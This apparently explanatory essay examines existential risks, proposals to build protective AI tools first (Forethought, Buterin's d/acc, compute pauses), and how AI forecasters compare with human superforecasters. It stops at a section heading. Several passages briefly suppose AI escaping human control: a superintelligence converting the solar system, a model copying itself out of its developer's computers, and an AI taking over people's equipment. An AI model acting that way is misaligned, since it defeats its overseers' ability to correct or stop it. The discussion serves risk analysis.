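# Using AI against existential risks, and who should direct the work

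## What existential risks are and what it means to direct work on them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse or lasting loss from which humanity's prospects never recover. An asteroid impact that killed everyone would be an example. A global catastrophe kills or harms a large share of humanity, but recovery is possible. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be a global catastrophe.

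Some researchers and AI developers argue that advanced AI could help people find, rank and reduce existential risks. Others respond that whoever decides which risks AI works on, and who may use it, gains a dangerous power. Neither claim can be tested without knowing which risks each side has in mind, and people disagree about that more than the short definition above suggests.

### Rival definitions

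Much of the academic discussion goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 paper *Existential Risks* sorted risks by scope (one person, a local group, or all of humankind) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is an endurable loss for one person, a recession is endurable for a local group, and the thinning of the ozone layer is endurable for humankind. A fatal car crash is terminal for one person, and a genocide is terminal for a local group. Existential risks are those that are terminal for humankind. Terminal outcomes include some that people survive, such as a life sentence, which Bostrom counts as terminal because the prisoner can never again live the sort of life he or she hoped for. By the same reasoning, humanity could survive an existential catastrophe in a condition it could not escape. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but endurable,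 since humanity could eventually recover.

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress defined existential risk more narrowly, as only the potential for human extinction. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which the research organisation RAND produced as the Act required, compares this definition with wider ones. The philosopher Toby Ord also counts a world locked under a totalitarian regime, and the United Nations' disaster-risk office includes any irreversible end of development. Definitions of extinction also vary, and some researchers use the term when fewer than 5,000 people remain alive. The RAND assessment interprets the Act broadly and considers harm to well-being and institutions as well as deaths.

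In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) surveyed the candidate definitions and found it "not completely clear" what an existential catastrophe is. One open question is whether to judge a catastrophe by how history turned out or by how far humanity's prospects had fallen at the time. Suppose a war leaves a million survivors with a fair chance of rebuilding, but they fail through bad luck. The war was an existential catastrophe by the first standard, but perhaps not by the second.

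In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a harsher criticism of the values built into the definition. Under the later version of Bostrom's account that they examine, permanently failing to reach the highest feasible level of technology is itself an existential catastrophe. A billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major technical progress would then belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war next decade, and they doubt that many people would agree. They want researchers to study what could kill or ruin humanity separately from the ethics of which futures are best.

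That separation seems sensible, though it can't be complete, because calling something a "lasting loss" requires a judgment about what counts as a loss. Every definition includes a plague that kills everyone. But when people go on living, under a permanent dictatorship or in a world that has stopped developing, the choice of definition decides whether the outcome counts as existential.

### The risks usually listed

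Willis and colleagues assessed six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Most lists of existential risks include some version of these, and many also include lasting tyranny.

An engineered pandemic could be existential if someone built a pathogen that spreads for a long time without symptoms and then kills most of the people it infects. Researchers dispute whether any disease could reach every isolated community on Earth. Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more frequent, but little evidence on how likely a laboratory accident or deliberate release is.

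Nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, for instance through failed harvests if soot from burning cities dimmed the sun. Scientists understand the direct effects well but the indirect ones much less, so they disagree about whether the initial survivors could stay alive. Bostrom counts an all-out war as an existential risk as long as nobody can be sure that humanity would survive it. He does not extend this to a smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan.

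AI would pose an existential risk if a system more capable than people pursued goals that conflicted with theirs and they could no longer correct it. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that is given a math problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a computer to solve it, killing the person who asked. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*, includes an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems among the technology's risks. Hundreds of AI researchers have signed a statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The RAND scientist Michael Vermeer is not persuaded. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (*Scientific American*, 2025), he wrote that pandemics and nuclear war seem to him more tangible concerns, and that it would be harder for a machine to wipe out humanity than films suggest.

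The case for calling climate change existential is weaker, at least for the warming that scientists expect. Willis and colleagues consider a rise of 2°C likely, and catastrophic for particular places and regions but not for the globe. They consider a rise above 4°C improbable but potentially catastrophic. Few researchers describe a direct route from heat to extinction, but extreme warming might end humanity's prospects if it broke the world's food supply or made other disasters, such as war, much harder to survive.

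Large asteroids and supervolcanoes could wreck the climate that farming depends on. Asteroids about three kilometres across strike roughly once every ten million years and would devastate the whole planet. The largest volcanic eruptions are far more frequent, occurring about once every 15,000 years, but humans survived the eruption of Toba, in what is now Indonesia, some 74,000 years ago. Bostrom left supervolcanoes off his list of existential risks because he considered them too unlikely to cause human extinction.

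A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if it didn't kill everyone, because it would rule out every other future. A tyranny that could end would not qualify. Whether any regime could last forever is an open question, though AI might help one to try. Ord's definition includes this outcome, but the American legal definition does not.

The hazards we have the best evidence about are mostly stable or declining. Geologists have a record of past impacts and eruptions, and Willis and colleagues expect those risks to stay level or fall over the coming decade. They expect the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change to rise because of what people do. They think the risk from AI is rising too, but they were too uncertain to say by how much. People who want to work on the greatest dangers therefore have to rely on judgement where there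 is the least data.

Judgements of this kind change. In 2002 Bostrom topped his list of sudden ways humanity could die out with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, in the form of microscopic robots that copy themselves and eat the biosphere. It is not among RAND's six. The Act uses the general phrase "emerging technologies", which Willis and colleagues narrowed to AI and synthetic biology. That was a judgement by a few analysts, though it may well have been right.

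### AI as a source of risk and as a remedy

The RAND assessment treats AI partly as a danger of its own, since it could destabilise governments and economies or leave people without control of their affairs, and partly as something that could amplify nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research group Forethought, goes further and calls rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk today. It also argues that the same progress, if handled correctly, could help humanity meet these dangers. Both claims can be true because the same capability can serve opposite purposes. For example, a system that can read the whole literature on viruses can help people design vaccines or biological weapons.

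Biologists have long called a tool or finding "dual use" when it serves both protection and attack. Bostrom recounts how Australian researchers, trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice, altered the mousepox virus and got a strain that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. Their results, which were soon published, also suggested how someone might make human smallpox deadlier.

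Among companies, frontier developers have the most to say about dual use in AI. These are the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A general model can do many kinds of tasks, so its developer can't know in advance everything customers will do with it.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Bostrom's calculating machine is misaligned because it kills the person who posed the problem, who wanted only an answer. Better alignment would reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but it would not reduce the dual-use problem. A perfectly aligned model will help a user who wants to build a weapon, unless someone has given it a rule against doing so.

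Forethought distinguishes three tasks AI could do to protect against existential risks: identifying a danger and the strategies that might meet it, coordinating on a strategy, and implementing it. These tasks can be very different, as defence against asteroids shows. Astronomers have to find the asteroid early, governments have to agree on who launches what and who is responsible if the attempt pushes it towards another country, and engineers then have to hit it.

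AI might help people notice risks, for example by forecasting or by spotting an unusual disease in hospital data. To help people agree on a response, Forethought suggests software that searches for bargains acceptable to all sides, or that checks whether the parties to a treaty are keeping it. AI might also help carry out a response, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or doing alignment research.

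Success at one task does not ensure success at the next. An early warning, for example, is no help if no government acts on it. Reaching agreement may be the hardest task for AI to help with, because parties who want different things can fail to agree even when they have all the facts. It is also where AI's help could most easily go wrong. Forethought warns that coordination tools could let small cliques gain and keep power, or commit humanity to a choice before it is wise enough to choose well.

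### What directing means

Directing means deciding what people use AI for. It works through five levers, and all of them are familiar from ordinary life.

- *Money.* A hospital that buys software to read X-rays, and not software to write bills, has directed AI by what it pays for.
- *Computing power.* A university with one cluster of AI chips may give the night hours to its climate scientists and turn its linguists away.
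- *Access.* A school may let teachers log in to a chatbot and keep pupils out.
- *The rules a model follows.* A bank may instruct its customer-service assistant never to recommend an investment.
- *Law.* A city council may forbid its police to use face recognition.

The means of directing this work are usually split among different groups. A foundation mostly has money. A frontier developer decides who gets its models and what rules the models follow, and it usually controls a great deal of computing power. Only states make law, which they can use to override the others. Forethought expects computing power to matter more once AI systems do much of the research, because the fields that get the most of it will then advance fastest.

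Law can also set priorities without forbidding anything. The 2022 Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to have a set of named threats assessed, which did not include lasting tyranny. Researchers then spent their time on those threats.

The main centres for studying existential risk are at a few elite universities, mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires and millionaires provide a disproportionate share of the funding. Cremer and Kemp think it highly risky to give so small a group privileged influence over the fate of the species. They also warn of "response risk", the chance that a measure against catastrophe does more harm than good. They concede that being unrepresentative does not make a view wrong. A small group might choose well, and in an emergency it might choose faster than a large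 one. But if it chooses badly, the people affected may have had no say in the decision and no way to correct it.

Judging any use of AI against these risks requires asking what the AI did, how well it worked, who chose the aim, who could object and who could stop it. In the hospital, the software marks possible tumours on X-rays, and doctors can check how well it does this by comparing its marks with later biopsies. The board chose the aim when it signed the contract. The radiologists can object, but only the board or a regulator can have the software switched off.

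## The proposal to build risk-reducing AI tools first

Many of the AI tools that might protect people from existential risks are at an early stage, and some do not exist yet. Some researchers want to build them sooner, so that they are ready before the dangers they are meant to guard against. This is an example of differential development, the strategy of speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that create it.

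### Where the idea comes from

The idea is much older than computers. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds an early version among the Mohists of ancient China, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and helped threatened cities defend themselves. If every city were hard to capture, wars of conquest would no longer be worth fighting. According to Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the modern term comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks.

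Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI safety, applied similar reasoning to AI in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A small group with enough talent and money can speed up a technology it likes. Slowing down a dangerous technology requires most of the people involved to cooperate, and stopping it requires nearly all of them. He therefore thought it more useful to ask which technologies people could realistically speed up or delay than whether the world should have them. But he worried about relying on defence because attack tends to need less sophisticated technology; guns, for example, appeared centuries before bulletproof vests. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues argued that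 a well-designed AI could help eradicate diseases and avert nuclear risks, and that governments would struggle to enforce a treaty restricting AI.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sets out the principle of slowing down harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones. Much then depends on the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people in almost every field, would nearly eliminate natural risks such as asteroids because it could deploy countermeasures. It could also help against dangerous human inventions. If advanced nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it and then superintelligence, whereas a superintelligence that comes first and goes well can make nanotechnology much safer. The obvious problem is that superintelligence is itself one of the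 worst existential risks.

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published the essay "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) reported that it was a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin welcomed technological progress but wanted it to favour defence. He also opposed safety plans that would give a small group "extreme and opaque power" (quoted by the cryptocurrency news site Unchained). He calls his approach d/acc, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

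In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that defence supports decentralisation because people who can easily defend themselves have less need of a protector. Where attack is easy, somebody will offer to protect everyone else and may then stay in charge permanently. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months because most buildings filter their air and about 60% of people put on a mask when a pocket tester detects the virus and stay home after a positive test. AI has a small part in the story, as an assistant on one person's own device that recommends the restaurants with the safest air.

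### Forethought's argument

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the case for building protective AI tools first in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, which Forethought published in March 2025. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some AI applications would make an existential catastrophe less likely.
2. People who try can make those applications arrive sooner.
3. Even a small speed-up could make a large difference.
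4. People can start on this work without first getting everyone else to agree.

They conclude that many more people in the existential-risk field should build risk-reducing AI tools, because the work lets a few people direct a great deal of machine labour and few people were doing it. They thought the right share was perhaps around 30% of the field when they wrote, and that it could reasonably pass half by the time the tools are a big deal. They don't derive the 30% from anything, so it is best to read it as far more people than were doing the work at the time.

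The tools fall into three groups, which match the tasks of noticing a danger, agreeing on a response and carrying it out. The tools for noticing include forecasting systems, fact-checkers and AI that helps with philosophy, since humanity might make a catastrophic moral error without realising it. The tools for agreeing include AI negotiators and arms inspectors. A negotiator could read each side's confidential position and propose a deal without showing either side the other's papers. An inspector could search a laboratory for forbidden weapons and report only whether it found any. A human inspector can't offer the same secrecy, because he would remember what else he saw. The tools for carrying out a response include automated safety research and better information security, which would make it harder for thieves to steal a powerful model or for a model to copy itself out of its developer's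 computers.

Such tools would almost certainly help if they worked. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe plausible ways the tools might work, but present no trials.

Nor do they expect anyone to bring an important tool forward by decades. If a tool is obviously profitable, a deliberate effort might gain only weeks or a few months. If it is less profitable or harder to imagine, the effort might gain many months or even years. Forethought describes four ways to do this:

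- *Data.* Someone who wants an assistant that stops officials from making disastrous decisions could compile a dataset of past mistakes. Someone who wants to automate a field of research could save the working notes and conversations that researchers usually throw away. Benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's performance, help too, because developers train their models to do well on them.
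- *Scaffolding.* This is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps to follow. The next generation of models may make it obsolete, but it can still be worth writing if it helps during a critical period.
- *Computing power.* A tool will improve faster if more chips are working on it, but the people who own the chips have to be willing to use them this way.
- *Adoption.* A tool may be ready before its users are. It may need a better interface, a name that people trust, or a government office that has prepared to use it.

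A few months could matter because Forethought expects AI to improve so fast that even a short delay could make a large difference in what a tool can do. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses a century's worth of progress in a decade. At that pace, one month would bring as much change as ten months used to. A small speed-up could also mean that a defence arrives before the danger instead of after it. For example, a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA is much more useful if it is running before AI models can help an amateur design a virus.

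The premise about acting without agreement is close to Yudkowsky's point about small groups. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that one team's breakthrough is enough to give the world a new tool, whereas holding a technology back requires restraining every team. If one investor is persuaded not to fund it, another may step in. Speeding up a tool also meets less opposition, since almost nobody objects to better defences against pandemics.

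### The design sketches

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt et al., 2026) later described what some of these tools might look like. It covers five areas: collective epistemics (how groups work out what to believe), help with personal decisions, strategic awareness, coordination and assurance.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) on collective epistemics describes a tool called "community notes for everything". Anyone who came across a misleading claim, anywhere on the internet, would also see context that a large proportion of readers find helpful. Another tool would highlight sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent the work they cite. Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob and Sourbut (2026) hope, in *Some tools for collective epistemics*, that honesty might start to be rewarded if people could easily see who is trustworthy. The strategic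 awareness tools would give many kinds of people and organisations a more accurate picture of their own situation.

*Design sketches for a more sensible world* invites others to build these tools, and warns that the best designs may turn out quite different. Some building has begun, and several projects from a 2025 fellowship are continuing, some with support from the Future of Life Foundation. Forethought accepts that users must be able to trust the underlying models, and that a lack of trust may hold some tools back. That seems right, since a fact-checker with a hidden bias could easily be worse than no fact-checker, because people would believe it.

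### A worked example of timing

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose AI makes a new weapon possible six months before a defence against it is ready. In each of those months, there is a 0.5% chance that someone uses the weapon and causes a catastrophe. Once the defence is ready, the chance falls to zero.

The chance of getting through one month safely is 0.995. The chance of getting through six is 0.995^6, or about 0.970, which leaves a 3.0% chance of catastrophe. More generally, the chance of catastrophe over *g* months without a defence is 1 − 0.995^*g*.

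| What the work achieves | Months without a defence | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 3.0% |
| Defence four months sooner | 2 | 1.0% |
| Defence four months sooner, weapon one month sooner | 3 | 1.5% |
| Defence four months sooner, weapon four months sooner | 6 | 3.0% |
| Defence six months sooner | 0 | 0% |

Speeding up the defence can be useful even if the weapon still comes first. Bringing the defence forward by four months removes two thirds of the risk. But each month that the same work also brings the weapon forward cancels roughly a quarter of that gain, so after four months none of it is left.

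The example makes defence look better than it usually is. If the defence only halved the monthly risk, having it four months sooner would reduce the total risk by about one percentage point, instead of the two points from a perfect defence, and the remaining risk would continue indefinitely. The example also leaves out what else people might do with the time before the weapon arrives. If the weapon arrives sooner, legislators and hospitals have less time to prepare for it, even if the defence also arrives sooner by the same amount.

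### Objections and replies

Some people fear that any work on AI applications brings powerful AI closer. Forethought replies that this depends on the application. Negotiation software, for example, is far from core AI research. Building it might attract investment by adding to the excitement about AI, but it would also draw talented people away from other AI work, and the overall effect on the pace of AI would probably be very small. Forethought concedes more about tools that automate research, because a method that speeds up research in one area may well speed it up in another. For such tools, it recommends comparing the benefit of having the tool early with the benefit of more time to prepare.

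It is reasonable to ask for this comparison, but nobody has good numbers for it. In the example above, someone would have to know whether the work hastens the weapon by one month or by four. If it hastens the weapon and the defence equally, the gap stays the same. The gap widens when the weapon depends mostly on software and the defence has to wait for factories, clinical trials or new laws. The objection is therefore strongest when the defence is slow to build in the physical world or when the tool is itself used to do AI research, and it is weak against a better interface for a contact-tracing app.

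Another worry is that the work is pointless because companies will build any useful tool as soon as it becomes profitable. A charity that pays for a tool may only displace a company that would have built it anyway. Waiting might also be cheaper, since better AI will make the tool easier to build. Forethought replies that markets take time to adjust, perhaps a year or two, and that this delay could fall in the period that matters. It also suggests choosing tools that would earn companies little, or work that will be slow to automate, such as biological experiments.

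Nielsen gives similar advice in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024): "Do work on non-market safety." An airline pays for safety because passengers avoid airlines whose planes crash, but no company loses customers for failing to detect the next pandemic. The reply is therefore convincing for disease monitoring but less so for negotiation software, which firms planning a merger would buy.

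The company Mechanize, which wants to automate the whole economy, takes the stronger view that the future of AI is already determined. Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects this and argues that people can achieve differential development. Even if every possible technology arrives eventually, changing the order by a few months would be enough for Forethought's proposal.

I find the problem of prediction harder to answer.

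In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls the Castle Bravo bomb, which the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. They were experts predicting the behaviour of a single device they had built. Predicting which AI tools the world will need is much harder. For example, a donor who followed Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks would have first funded defences against tiny robots, which nobody has yet built.

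Forethought mostly discusses a narrower version of this problem, in which the tools themselves go out of date. Deep learning, for example, made older translation software obsolete. Forethought recommends aiming at the near future and investing in things that will outlast a particular model, such as good datasets. This is sensible, but a good dataset can still be about the wrong danger. Tools that help against many dangers, such as secure computers, are a safer choice for people who don't trust their own predictions.

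Coordination tools may work as their makers intended and still do harm. Software that helps a hundred countries agree on a treaty could also help five companies fix prices or a few officers plan a coup. Tools for making binding commitments add the danger of extortion, since a threat is more frightening when the person making it can't back down. Forethought raised these problems itself and has since looked for designs that favour defence. Its *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes secure AI intermediaries that people could trust with sensitive information, along with better monitoring and transparency.

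Monitoring could help outsiders discover a conspiracy, and they would have a strong reason to block it. But they would first have to recognise what they were seeing, and then coordinate. A good design is unlikely to be enough if the conspirators get the tools a year before everyone else.

### Slowing the danger down

Buterin found one criticism of his 2023 essay more compelling than the others. If superintelligence is only a few years away, the critics said, there is no time to build all these defences, so people must also slow down the dangerous work. In the worked example, delaying the weapon by four months reduces the risk as much as speeding up the defence by four months. Forethought agrees that slowing risky developments should be part of the approach, but considers it less promising and less neglected than speeding up protective tools.

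Buterin would start with legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI. He also suggests holding people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and does catastrophic harm with it, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would cover every such chip at once, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. Buterin regards this as a stopgap because he expects a laptop to match what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier, so people would have to use the pause to build lasting defences.

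Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, had proposed a much longer delay, putting off superintelligence until 2040. The group's researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, but they think people can slow it down until the world is ready. Either plan would need powerful governments to agree, the difficulty Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hoped to avoid.

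### Who directs the work if anyone can start

Forethought counts it as an advantage that people can build protective tools in parallel, without competing for a few positions of influence. This is true of the early steps. A graduate student can compile a dataset of diplomatic mistakes, and a small company can improve a contact-tracing app, without asking permission. But they can also ignore anyone who objects. When many groups can each act alone, the one that goes ahead may be the one that most overestimates the benefits, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

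The later steps of the proposal depend on a few people in positions of influence, even though anyone can do the early work. Forethought wants the most important tools to be among the first to receive large amounts of automated research, so it hopes to win over the leaders of AI companies, governments and other influential people. Many teams might build prototypes, but the owners of the computing power would choose which ones to develop at scale. Their choices matter more as AI does more of the research.

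Money has a similar effect, since tools with no market depend on donors, who have their own priorities. Buterin has tried to give more people a say in what gets funded through a scheme called deep funding. Jurors answer small questions, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to project C, and by how much. Anyone may submit an AI model that estimates the answers to all the remaining questions. The scheme then combines the models, weighting them to best fit the jurors' answers, and uses the result to set each project's share of the money. He describes the AI models as the engine and the people as the steering wheel. Someone must still choose the jurors and decide which outcomes are worth funding.

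## Forecasting systems and the ranking of risks

AI forecasters, one of the tools on Forethought's list, already exist, and several public contests have compared them with people. A trustworthy probability for each existential risk would show donors and governments which risks are largest. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters. It is much harder to find out whether they can usefully estimate the chance of human extinction.

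### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually a general language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with scaffolding that takes it through a research routine. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried one made by the company FutureSearch. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, and he asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents (copies of the model that each take part of the job) and opened 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, with a list of conditions that would all have to hold. For instance, a remedy would have to work against more than 200 viruses, and people would have to keep using it against a mild illness.

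Forecasting systems start by gathering evidence. The system built by the company Cassi AI splits a question into smaller ones, writes search queries for them and discards old or irrelevant results. GreeneiBot2, which won a tournament for bots in spring 2026, queries several news and search services at once and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question.

The model then drafts an estimate. Metaculus, the forecasting platform that ran the spring tournament, also enters simple bots of its own and publishes their instructions. Before giving a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario each for No and Yes. Metaculus also tells the model that good forecasters lean towards the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most questions, but it could mislead a system asked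 about a disaster that has never happened.

Most of the leading systems produce several draft forecasts, often with models from different companies, and combine them. If five drafts give 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 30%, the median is 7%, and the 30% outlier doesn't distort it. In Cassi, another language model reviews the reasoning in the drafts and produces a final number.

When the question resolves, the organisers score the forecast. Developers can also test the model on old questions, giving it only the information available at the time and checking whether new instructions would have improved its forecasts. A human forecaster can't do this because she already knows what happened.

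### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and it rains, her score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it stays dry, her score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who answers 50% scores 0.25 whether or not it rains. Contests average the scores over many questions.

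If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term comes from the randomness of the event, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the penalty for getting the chance wrong. It is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by giving their honest estimate.

### Contests against people

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from research led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead.

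The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, compares AI systems with superforecasters on an ongoing test called ForecastBench. As Epoch AI notes, the test covers only events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. Half of the questions are "dataset" questions, which software generates from series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are "market" questions, taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives their Brier score as 0.081, against 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

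By July 2026 the gap had almost closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. FRI could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, and Cassi's was the best of these. The p-value for its comparison with superforecasters was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which FRI had not seen any AI system do before.

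However, these superforecasters made their predictions in 2024. FRI compares them with newer systems using a statistical adjustment, which it warns becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the people in the 2024 round had worked largely alone and rarely revised their forecasts. Superforecasters normally argue in teams and keep updating. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making this objection, but FRI did compare newer systems with people who were not working at their best.

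The AI systems may also owe some of their accuracy to market prices, which they can see when they answer market questions. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the forecasters on ForecastBench with those prices. Of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system can therefore reach the top largely by keeping to the market price when that price is good. This would help little with existential risks, which have no good price to copy because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

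On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. The questions covered about four months and included the price of Brent crude oil, limits on new data centres and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship would spread to at least five non-passengers. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours with about $2,000 worth of data and computing power. His bot beat those of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. But the cup's entrants aren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups, describes results like these as "more like exhibition results" than those of strict head-to-head contests.

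Metaculus runs a stricter comparison called FutureEval, in which bots compete against ten people it calls Pro Forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of those questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then compared the Pros' median forecasts with the median forecasts of the ten best bots, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy and a negative number means the Pros were more accurate.

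| Season | Bots' score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the latest of these in December. The Pros' lead was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Combining forecasts helped the bots only up to a point, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

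Together these results are good evidence that the best AI forecasters roughly match skilled people on ordinary questions over a few months. They are also much cheaper and faster. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. None of the contests tested forecasts over decades.

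### What people estimate

The largest attempt to get careful human estimates of existential risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. FRI paid for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

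FRI could not wait until 2100 to award the prizes, so it used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and specialists would answer, and earned more for better predictions. This rewards people for understanding the opinions of others, which may or may not be related to forecasting the future accurately.

The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most on AI, which specialists in that field gave a 3% chance of causing extinction, compared with 0.38% from superforecasters.

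Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, sets the superforecasters' medians beside the estimates that Toby Ord published in 2020:

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 (superforecasters) | Extinction by 2100 (superforecasters) | Existential catastrophe by 2120 (Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
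| Asteroids, volcanoes and other non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 16.67% |

The superforecasters put nuclear war first for catastrophe but AI first for extinction. So even people who agree on every number can disagree about which risk is largest, depending on whether they care most about global catastrophes or existential ones. Ord considers engineered pathogens 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters consider nuclear war about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Ord's definition is broader and his date is later, but it's hard to see how that could reverse the order.

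For AI alone, the estimates of extinction or existential catastrophe that Hadshar collects run from 0.0005% to 10%, a factor of 20,000.

Four months of argument did little to narrow the disagreement between the two groups. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that supported what they already thought, especially when they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In comments on FRI's announcement, some participants blamed long threads of hasty notes and mostly anonymous teammates. Another commenter noted that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The specialists also weren't a random sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long worried about existential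 risk.

FRI later scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved and published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress and were too optimistic about green technology, such as machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

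FRI found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. If the more accurate forecasters had shared a view of the long-run risks, that would have been some reason to believe them.

### Why a good record says little about rare events

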